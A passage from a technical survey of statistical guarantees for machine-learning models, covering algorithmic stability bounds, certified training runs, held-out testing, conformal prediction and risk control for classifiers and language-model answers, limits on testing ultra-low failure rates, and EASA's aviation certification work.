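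The rate can't be improved much. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs a procedure with stability γ whose gap is at least γ/4 + L/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. The inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, and the correct output for each input is the input itself. For both members of a pair, the procedure outputs a point slightly away from zero, towards the member that appeared in training. This lowers the loss on that member and raises it equally on the other, so the training error falls while the population risk stays the same.

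### Stability constants derived by hand

To use these bounds, a developer needs a value for γ. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived one for stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs whose training sets differ in one example. At each step, the runs use the differing example with probability 1/n, and their weights then move apart by at most 2αG, where α is the step size and G the largest possible gradient. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the steps are small enough, the other steps never increase the distance. The result is

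γ ≤ (2G²/n) · (sum of the step sizes).

With G = 1, a step size of 0.01 and 50,000 examples used one at a time, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 2 after a hundred.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so ordinary steps can also drive the runs apart. Each step can multiply the distance between them by 1 + αs, where s limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. If αs is 0.01, then 10,000 steps can multiply the distance by about 10⁴³. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t at step t, but their bound is still useful only if the number of steps grows at most slightly faster than n. *Stability of SGD* (2021) improved their analysis and proved a matching lower bound, so better algebra alone cannot remove this limitation.

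The assumptions also fail for common networks. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (2022) notes that every such analysis of non-convex losses needs a finite s, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches on. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) adds that these analyses require the weights of the two runs to stay close. Two networks with very different weights can compute the same function, for instance if their hidden units are in a different order.

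Running the procedure many times and observing the changes does not solve the problem either. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) proves limits on what any such test can establish without assumptions about the procedure or the data. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the analysis to testers with limited computing power and finds that testing is hard even when the tester knows the exact formula of every fitted model.

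### Why memorised noise makes training unstable

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a dog labeled "cat". An interpolating network predicts "cat" for this photograph. If the developer replaces the example and retrains, the network will probably predict "dog", so replacing one example can completely change the prediction, at least at that input.

An interpolating model has no loss on its own training examples, so the second term on the right of the identity for the average gap is always zero, and the on-average stability is at least the expected population risk. In the earlier example with one random label in ten, no predictor can err on fewer than 9 percent of new labels, so all three stability measures are at least 0.09 under zero-one loss, however many training examples there are. The example network fits its 50,000 labels exactly, so certifying stability is no easier than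 certifying the population risk.

Bousquet and colleagues suggest replacing the training error with the leave-one-out error, found by training without one example, testing on that example, and averaging the results over all examples. This approach works for nearest-neighbour rules, which copy the label of the closest training input and so interpolate. Computing the leave-one-out error for the example network would take 50,000 training runs. They say more work is needed to get useful stability results for realistic interpolating procedures.

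El Harzli and colleagues show that a network that fits the data with the smallest possible weights is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer is nearly rank one, meaning it passes on little more than a single number. They also construct a case without such a layer in which the later layers destroy the stability. Their result assumes that some network with bounded weights fits the data however large the training set grows, an assumption that random labels would probably violate. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) sketches a proof that in some cases of benign overfitting, no certificate that follows the effect of replacing one training example through training can be small. Stability is therefore one of several possible reasons for good generalisation.

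### Verifying a training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute the stability constant instead of deriving it. They fix the observed training set S and treat stability as a specification, a precise property that a program can try to prove. The specification is that replacing any one example in S with any other changes the loss by at most ε(S). They use Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues developed in a 2025 paper of the same name, partly to limit the damage an attacker can do by altering training data.

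The tool keeps an interval for every weight that contains all the values the weight could have reached if up to k examples had been different. At the start each interval is a single point. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The tool passes every example through the network with intervals in place of weights, which gives an interval for each output.
2. It works backwards through the network to obtain an interval for each example's gradient.
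3. It finds the largest and smallest average gradient that k replacements could cause.
4. It updates the interval of each weight accordingly.

A replacement example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the training procedure must clip each gradient entry to a range from −κ to κ. Suppose every step uses 500 examples, κ is 0.1 and the step size is 0.05, as in several of the experiments. In the first step, replacing one example can shift a weight by at most 0.05 × 0.2/500 = 0.00002. From the second step on, the gradients of the other 499 examples are uncertain too, because they depend on weights that are now known only to within an interval, so the uncertainty compounds with each step.

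The final intervals contain every model that training could have produced, but also many that it could not. If w lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts w − w between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The tool also uses the worst replacement for each weight separately, while a real replacement is the same for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues describe tighter methods based on mixed-integer programming, which need much more computation. All of these calculations fix the starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as the step size.

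The tool passes a test example through the network, using the final intervals as weights, to get a range of possible losses. The loss on that example can change by at most the width of this range.

### From one training set to the distribution

A small ε(S) is not yet a generalisation bound. The average gap is at most the average of ε over all training sets, and the observed set may be unusually stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker solve this problem with an idea from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. They define a smoothed sensitivity,

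B(S) = max over all S* of ε(S*) · exp(−β · d(S, S*)),

where d(S, S*) is the number of examples in which the two sets differ and β > 0 is a number chosen in advance. Less stable training sets count, but they count less the further they are from S. Replacing one example changes ln B by at most β, so its value on the observed sample is unlikely to be far below its average. Theorem 1 follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

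E[ R(A(S′)) − Rₙ(A(S′)) ] ≤ B(S) · exp( β · √( (n/2) · ln(1/δ) ) + nβ²/8 ),

where the average on the left is over fresh training sets S′ of the same size.

Their default is β = 1/√n, which makes the exponential factor 3.9 at 95 percent confidence for every n. The smoothing can increase the bound by a larger factor. Suppose there are 500 examples and the certified value of ε after k replacements is k + 1 times its value at S. The maximum then occurs at 21 replacements, B(S) is 8.6 times ε(S), and the final bound is 33 times ε(S). The verifier must therefore certify small values of ε for about twenty simultaneous replacements, not just one.

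Computing B(S) does not require a separate run for every k, because intervals that allow for 100 replacements also cover any smaller number. One run must allow all n examples to change, and it gives an upper limit for every ε. If the weights or losses in that run have no finite range, the bound is infinite. Clipping limits how far the weights can move. With the settings above, no weight can move more than 0.5 in 100 steps, whatever the data. The method does not need a convex or smooth loss, and it remains valid at step sizes where the formulas of Hardt and colleagues do not.

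### Experiments up to language-model classifiers

All the networks that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker certified were small, and most had one hidden layer of 16 units. The times below are for computing bounds from 100 values of k, after 100 training steps on 500 examples.

| Task | What the certificate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two interleaved crescents of points | Whole network | 2.6 s (3.5 s for uniform stability) |
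| Odd or even handwritten digits | Network on 50 summary features per image | 2.6 s |
| Animals or other objects in ImageNet photographs | Classifier on features from a frozen ResNet-18 | 2.5 s |
| Hate speech on Twitter | Classifier on the outputs of a frozen language model | 2.0 s |

The language models were Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In every setting, the bounds were valid and much tighter than the earlier valid alternatives, by orders of magnitude according to Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker. They were competitive with numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. On the crescents, one of those estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap. Uniform stability is pessimistic because it depends on the least stable test point, which on the crescents usually lay far from any data.

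However, being much tighter than a vacuous bound is a modest standard. The bounds loosened as the ImageNet classifiers grew from one hidden layer to five. Tighter clipping improved the bounds for the language-model classifiers but also limits how far training can move the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a bound may be lower because the verifier's task was easier, not because the model generalises better.

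### The average gap and the model at hand

Theorem 1 bounds the average gap of the training procedure, not the gap of the network the developer trained. A procedure with a small average gap can still produce a bad model from an unlucky sample, and negative gaps on some samples can offset large positive ones on others.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a bound for the trained model itself. With 500 examples and 95 percent confidence, it is about 56 times γ̂ plus 0.055 times the range of the loss. Here γ̂ is the verifier's upper bound on how much the loss can change when all 500 examples are replaced. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is below 1 only if γ̂ is less than about 0.017. But if a model learns anything substantial from its data, its loss should change by more than that when all the data is replaced, so learning well conflicts severely here with being able to confirm it.

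The certificates for digits, photographs and tweets also rely on 500 or 1,000 labelled validation examples, at least as many as in the training set. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing the trained model on 1,000 fresh examples would bound its population risk to within 3.9 percent of the loss range. The stability certificate provides information about the training procedure that a test does not, but the test is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular model.

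The digit classifier has fewer than 900 weights, compared with 10 million in the example network. In the language-model experiments, the certificate covers only the small classifier and treats the billions of weights beneath it as fixed. As with the fine-tuning bounds of Zhu and colleagues, the language model must be independent of the training examples, which is doubtful for a public collection of tweets from 2017. The bounds take only seconds to compute. The main obstacle to scaling up is that the intervals widen with depth and training time, although larger batches slow this widening.

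### Machine-checked theorems

In this method a program verifies the training run, but Theorem 1 has an ordinary written proof. An older line of work uses computers to check the theorems. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCERT, a system for proving generalisation bounds in the proof assistant Coq, which checks every logical step. The paper uses MLCERT to prove bounds, based on training or test error, for networks trained with TensorFlow on an extended version of MNIST.

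Later projects use the proof assistant Lean. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) formalizes one of the classical bounds. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes that work as limited to simple settings and develops the more advanced probability theory that modern bounds require.

Such checking can catch mistakes, though it does not make a bound tighter. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's shorthand for the exponential factor in Theorem 1 puts the last term inside the square root instead of outside it. At 95 percent confidence and with the default β, the shorthand gives 3.6 instead of the correct 3.9, so a developer who relied on it would report a bound about 7 percent too low.

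## Guarantees computed from fresh data

The developer of the example network held back 10,000 labelled images. Training did not use them, so for these images the network counts as a model chosen in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it without any union bound. At 95 percent confidence,

R(h) ≤ (error on the held-out images) + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ).

The square root is 0.012. If the network errs on 500 of the 10,000 images, its population risk is at most 6.2 percent. The finite-class bound for the same network was 47, or 4,700 percent. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a network with ten trillion weights would have the same margin.

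Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it is wider than necessary when errors are rare. Since each answer is either right or wrong, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution exactly. A computer can find the largest population risk at which 500 or fewer errors on the 10,000 images would still have a 5 percent chance, which is 5.4 percent. For a network with no errors on those images, the exact bound is 0.03 percent, although certifying much lower failure rates takes far more images. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that population risk over the inputs met in operation is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Safety engineers therefore already know how to use the result of such a test.

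### Why anyone would want a generalisation bound instead

A held-out test provides a guarantee for the exact network that the developer will deploy. It assumes only that the test images are drawn independently from the distribution of images the network will process in use. Bounds computed from training data need the same assumption and are usually much looser, so their value is open to question.

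One argument for computing a bound from the training data is that images reserved for testing can't be used for training. Developers typically reserve 10 to 35 percent of their data, according to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025). A bound that works on the training data would let them train on everything. But this helps only if the bound is about as tight as one computed from test data, which is hard to achieve. For a compression bound computed from all 60,000 images to have a margin of 0.012, the network's description could be no longer than about 14 bits.

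Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published PAC-Bayes certificates with priors learned from part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated the bound that an ordinary test on the remaining data would have given for the network at the prior's centre. This test bound was lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate in 13 of 14 cases, and in the other case the certificate was lower by 0.6 percentage points. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the test bound was 1.20 percent and the certificate was 1.55 percent. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 15.6 and 16.7 percent.

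Losing training data matters more when labels are scarce. With 200 labelled medical records, testing on 50 of them gives a margin of 17 percentage points and leaves only 150 for training. Retraining on all 200 afterwards would probably produce a better model, but the certificate would still apply only to the old one.

A test measures performance without explaining it, which is another argument for generalisation bounds, but the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds also explain little. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that for most such bounds, the best value that any posterior can achieve depends only on how training error is distributed among models drawn from the prior. A good bound therefore needs a prior that already gives enough weight to good models. For example, one standard bound can certify an error of 1.5 percent from 60,000 examples, at 96.5 percent confidence, only if the prior gives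 a probability of at least five in a trillion to models with a training error below 1.65 percent.

This requirement is harder to meet than it may sound. Suppose a prior already sorted handwritten digits perfectly into 20 clusters and only the digit assigned to each cluster was random. Its probability of such a low error would be of the order of 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small. A prior trained on part of the data does meet the requirement, but only because the network at its centre already generalises, so the bound "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". Picard-Weibel and colleagues think more highly of bounds whose prior favours compressible networks, though they credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes.

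Reusing one test set is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer tests K networks on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best. Its low error may be partly luck. Gerchinovitz and colleagues correct for this by applying the union bound again, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). The margin grows from 1.2 percentage points for one network to 2.2 for 1,000 networks and 2.9 for a million.

This correction is valid only if the developer fixed all K networks before seeing any test results. In practice, developers look at a result, change something and test again, so the later networks depend on the test images. A union bound can still cover this if it counts every network the developer might have tested. If the developer learns only whether each network passed, ten rounds can lead to at most 1,023 different networks, and the margin is again 2.2 points. A hundred rounds raise it to 6.0 points.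 If the developer sees the exact number of errors each time, ten rounds raise it to 6.6 points.

These are worst-case figures, but they show that reusing a test set weakens its guarantee. A training-data bound that holds for every model at once is not weakened this way. The simplest alternative is to keep a second set of images unused until the final network is ready.

### Conformal prediction

A test bound is a single number for the whole network. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, uses held-out data to say something about each new input. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

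1. The developer chooses a score that measures how badly a label fits an image. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the label.
2. The developer computes the score of the true label for each of n held-out "calibration" images. Suppose there are nine, with scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α = 0.2 this is rank 8, so the threshold is 0.60.
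4. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most 0.60.

If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.41 for "dog" and 0.04 for "fox", the scores are 0.45, 0.59 and 0.96, and the prediction set is {cat, dog}. A clear photograph with a probability of 0.97 for "cat" gets the set {cat}. The guarantee, called marginal coverage, is

P( the prediction set contains the true label ) ≥ 1 − α.

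The proof assumes only that the nine calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. If there are no ties, the score of the new image's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten scores. The prediction set misses the true label only if this score is above the eighth smallest calibration score, which means it ranks 9 or 10. This happens with probability 2/10, and ties can only reduce that probability.

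The argument does not depend on how the network works or how good it is. A poor network still gets valid sets, but they are large. With too few calibration images, every set contains all the labels and is useless. For α = 0.05 and nine images, the threshold would have to be the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite. At least 19 images are needed for this α. The calibration images must also not have been used to train the network. The example network fits its training images exactly, so their scores are typically close to zero, and a threshold computed from them would be far too low.

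The probability in the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new images, as Gerchinovitz and colleagues stress. A developer has only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky one. With nine calibration images, as above, the threshold has about a 7 percent chance of covering fewer than 60 percent of future images instead of the target of 80 percent. More data makes such a shortfall much less likely. If the developer of the example network uses all 10,000 held-back images and a target of 95 percent, actual coverage will usually be within half a percentage point of the target.

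### Controlling other kinds of error

A missing label is not always the error that matters. When a network marks the pixels of an image that show a tumour, a doctor cares about the share of the tumour it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never increases as a setting λ becomes more cautious. Here, a higher λ could mean marking more pixels. With Lᵢ(λ) as the loss on calibration example i, the developer picks the smallest λ for which

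( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. The extra B is the largest loss the new example could have. A developer who also knew the new example could have kept the average loss over all n + 1 examples at or below α with a λ no higher than this one. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the developer's λ is at most α. The λ actually chosen is at least as cautious, so it cannot increase that loss. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

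One test used images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing 10 percent of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the network missed an average of 9.87 percent of polyp pixels per image. The standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so the measured rate must have been above 10 percent on many of them. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average.

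Some users want confidence in the particular setting they deploy. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that returns a setting whose population risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For each candidate setting, the method tries to reject the hypothesis that the risk is above α. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and the measured risk R̂ is below α, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of measuring a risk this low under that hypothesis by exp(−2n(α − R̂)²). The developer accepts the setting if this bound is small enough.

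Under the union bound, the highest measured risk at which a setting can be accepted falls as the number of candidates grows. With 10,000 images, 100 candidates and both α and δ at 5 percent, it is 3.05 percent. Another method tests the settings in an order fixed beforehand, usually starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first failure. The limit is then 3.78 percent, however many candidates there are. This method needs no correction for the number of candidates because it can accept an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If the first setting fails, the method certifies nothing.

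Without such an order, skipping the correction weakens the guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims out of vision-language models' answers, calculates that separate tests at a target of 10 percent support a joint guarantee of only 17 percent.

Learn-then-Test also works when caution can increase the loss, such as the error rate among the inputs a network chooses to answer. Raising the confidence threshold for answering can remove more right answers than wrong ones, so this rate can go up. Conformal risk control can fail badly for such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to these losses using a form of algorithmic stability. If removing one calibration example barely moves the threshold, the error rate can exceed the target α only slightly. With 10,000 examples, a target of 5 percent and a threshold that moves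 by ten places in the ranking on average, the excess is at most 0.2 percentage points. Angelopoulos suggests estimating this movement by resampling the data, but this makes the bound partly an estimate.

Conformal risk control can also be too cautious, because it always allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, compute how much of the permitted risk is unused and use the remainder to choose less cautious settings. Their method is never more cautious than the original and has the same guarantee. On CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories), with 50 calibration images and a target of 15 percent, it raised the average risk from 14.21 to 14.95 percent and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 to 8.92 labels. The gain should be much smaller with large calibration sets.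 With 10,000 calibration examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the original method typically leaves at most 0.02 percentage points of the permitted risk unused.

### Answers from language models

A language model's answer may contain many claims, and listing every possible answer is impractical. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed removing doubtful claims instead. In the procedure outlined in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), a program splits each answer into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score. For every calibration question, false claims are identified by people or from reference answers, and the question's score is the highest confidence given to any of them. The conformal threshold is a high quantile of these scores, and the program deletes claims below it from new answers.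 With probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining claims in a new answer are true.

An answer with no claims left also satisfies this guarantee. Deleting claims can make the text disjointed, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that using a language model to repair it may introduce new false claims. The paper instead proposes making reliable answers more likely during generation.

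In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested how often certification succeeds when a model may decline to answer. The study used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion weights and eight datasets for tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. For each combination of model, dataset, confidence score and target, Kotte looked for a score threshold above which the error was at most the target, with 90 percent confidence. Of the 716 combinations with targets of up to 20 percent, Kotte certified 51 using Hoeffding's inequality, 72 using a bound that takes the variance of the errors into account, and 80 using a more elaborate sequential test.

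Most of the failures occurred because the models made too many errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 240 of 1,000 questions and the target error rate is 10 percent. Even if it could recognise its wrong answers perfectly, it would have to decline 156 questions to leave 84 errors among 844 answers. In general, a model with error rate μ must decline at least a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs to meet a target error rate α, whatever statistical method is used. The models averaged an error rate of 80 percent on one set of open-ended factual questions, for which this minimum was 78 percent.

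Kotte's certificates also require the calibration questions to resemble the later ones. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

### Coverage for each input

Like population risk, marginal coverage is an average over inputs, so it can hide a group for which the predictions are always wrong. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a predicted range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Suppose 4 percent of patients are under 25, and the range is wrong for all of them. The method still reaches 95 percent coverage if its ranges are right for 99 percent of the other patients. Conformal risk control has the same weakness.

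Conditional coverage would require the range to contain the true outcome with 95 percent probability for every possible combination of age, symptoms and other measurements. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out if the guarantee must hold for every distribution. When measurements are continuous, practically no two patients have the same ones, so the data cannot show how outcomes vary among patients with exactly the same measurements. A method that makes no assumptions must therefore allow for any outcome at those measurements, and its ranges are infinitely long on average.

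A weaker requirement is 95 percent coverage in every group that includes at least 10 percent of patients. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5 percent coverage overall. If more than 5 percent of the predictions for such a group were wrong, more than 0.5 percent of all predictions would be wrong. But the ranges may be much wider than 95 percent coverage would normally need. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, because the requirement covers every conceivable group, including one made up mostly of patients whose predictions are wrong.

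Useful guarantees are possible for groups that the developer defines beforehand. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately, which leaves less data for each. If the 10,000 held-back images fall into 100 groups of 100, coverage within a group typically varies by about 2 percentage points from one calibration set to another, compared with 0.2 points for a single threshold based on all the images. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues' method gives ranges close to the best of their type if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with the number of calibration examples. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the total number of examples, no method can do essentially better than the easy solution, at least if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data.

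Recent methods for language models follow this approach. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended claim filtering to guarantees for subgroups of prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) varies the threshold with features of the prompt, since a single threshold can give too little coverage on hard prompts and too much on easy ones. The impossibility results imply that, without further assumptions about the data, any such guarantee depends on the chosen groups or features, so the model could still be wrong on every prompt in a group that nobody defined.

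## Failure rates too low to measure by testing

If the example network makes no errors on its 10,000 held-back images, the test can support an upper limit on its error rate no lower than 0.03 percent. Engineers who build flight or nuclear reactor controls need failure rates thousands or millions of times lower, and the main obstacle to confirming such rates by testing is the number of images required.

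### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a network errs with probability p on each of n independent tests. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, a clean record rules out every p for which this probability is below 0.05, so the largest p that remains solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

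p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a network's failure rate is below one in a billion, a developer needs about 3 billion tests with no errors. At 99 percent confidence, the developer needs about 4.6 billion. If the network makes a single error, the developer needs about 4.7 billion tests to support the same claim at 95 percent confidence.

A network that only just meets the target, with a true error rate of one in a billion, has a 5 percent chance of passing this test by getting through 3 billion tests without an error. A network needs an error rate about 28 times lower than the target to have a 90 percent chance of passing.

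Testing the network on 3 billion images is hard because every image needs a correct label and must be drawn independently from the conditions of use. One processor running the network at 1,000 images a second would finish in 35 days, but a person labelling one image every ten seconds without a break would need about 950 years. Successive video frames are not independent, so recording billions of them would not be enough.

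### Life-critical software

Software engineers met this problem long before neural networks were common. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft or reactors, for which the usual requirement is a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, it fails at some point during t hours with probability

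1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight, p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years. The zero-failure rule requires testing for three times as long without a failure.

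Speeding up testing helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in use. A program that receives one input a day but takes a tenth of a second to test could reach the target in little more than a year of testing, but a flight control program receives inputs too often to save much time this way.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to repair each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

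The second is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

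A developer cannot establish independence by testing either. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be about 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. If the true joint rate is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failures. The same objection applies, perhaps more strongly, to a group of neural networks that vote, because networks trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training data.

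Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or give up trying to establish reliability by experiment. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

A further difficulty with machine learning is that its actual error rates are often high enough to measure easily. *Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance* (2024) describes a "glass ceiling" at around one error per thousand inferences (answers from the model). It argues that fault-tolerant designs and careful development together cannot close the gap to safety-critical requirements. The ceiling is an observation about current practice, not a theorem, and it must vary with the task. Still, a few thousand test images are enough to show that a network with this error rate falls short, so ruling it out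 does not require billions of tests.

One wrong answer need not cause an accident. A system that detects other aircraft records each one in many successive frames, and a tracker can tolerate a few missed detections. If errors in different frames were independent, a network that missed one frame in a thousand would miss three in a row only once in a billion. But an aircraft that is hard to see against a cloud in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the errors are not independent and the calculation fails, as it does for redundant programs.

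### Aviation regulators and generalisation bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, is the regulator that has looked most directly at learning theory as possible evidence of reliability. In 2019 it began a project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control, on how to approve neural networks for safety-critical use.

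Their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, appeared in March 2020. It examined how networks generalise and classified the available generalisation bounds. It also introduced a W-shaped development process, which EASA described as a key enabler for certifying machine learning. In the ordinary V-shaped process for aviation software, engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of each level. The W-shaped process adds a second V for the learned part, in which developers must justify the data and the training as well as the program.

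*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, sets out the development steps. The developer first assembles data that match the requirements, then chooses metrics and candidate designs, and trains until one model remains. The developer evaluates this model on a test set to obtain performance guarantees and find the cases where it fails. The developer then installs the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because converting it for that hardware can change its outputs. The last step is an independent check that the developer used the data correctly throughout.

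They also warn against uncontrolled reuse of the test set. The guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution identified during development, so the system needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs in flight.

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers teams of people and AI. The paper sets objectives for anyone seeking approval, in areas including data management, learning assurance, explainability and human factors. It also addresses challenges such as the balance between bias and variance (roughly, between a model too rigid to fit the task and one too sensitive to its particular training sample) and the absence of "unintended behaviour". EASA calls the objectives usable but not definitive, and can refer to them in individual certification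 projects until formal rules exist.

The concept paper left some of the means of meeting its objectives to be developed through research, in particular by a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA lists "generalisation guarantee" as one of the project's three technical themes. The contractors were Airbus Protect; LNE, the French national metrology laboratory; and Numalis, which makes software for validating AI. They worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control instructions, detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft (ACAS Xu).

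The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) updated the first Daedalean report's classification of bounds. The consortium then computed some of them, first for miniature models and then for the aviation tasks. The bounds on the generalisation gap could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep networks. The consortium also warned developers that some measures based on the size of the weights fall as generalisation gets worse, which agrees with the reversed rankings that Jiang and colleagues found.

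In place of tight bounds, the consortium recommends a combination of evidence:

- statistical hypothesis tests on data that the model has not seen;
- simulation of different operating scenarios;
- conformal prediction;
- analysis of the remaining errors, since 95 percent accuracy means little until one knows where the other 5 percent occur;
- formal verification of particular properties, where the network is small enough.

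These recommendations do not bind EASA, and none can establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The first and third are limited by sample size, like any other test. Simulation can supply many more cases, but its results apply to real flights only as far as the simulator resembles them. Error analysis may be the most useful in practice, because engineers can use it to identify which failures the rest of the aircraft must tolerate. The consortium considered formal methods unsuitable for checking the stability of training, because it thought training algorithms were probably still too large. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's later certificates cover training, but only for very small networks.

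EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, so the framework was still a draft at the start of 2026. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. This phase of the agency's work runs until 2027 and includes a third issue of the concept paper, according to Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

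EASA's approach resembles the second of Butler and Finelli's options. Much of the confidence in a learned component comes from how its developers built and checked it, as with other aviation software, and from limits on what the component may do by itself. Measured performance adds to this confidence, but a test set of feasible size cannot justify it alone.

### Verifying regions instead of points

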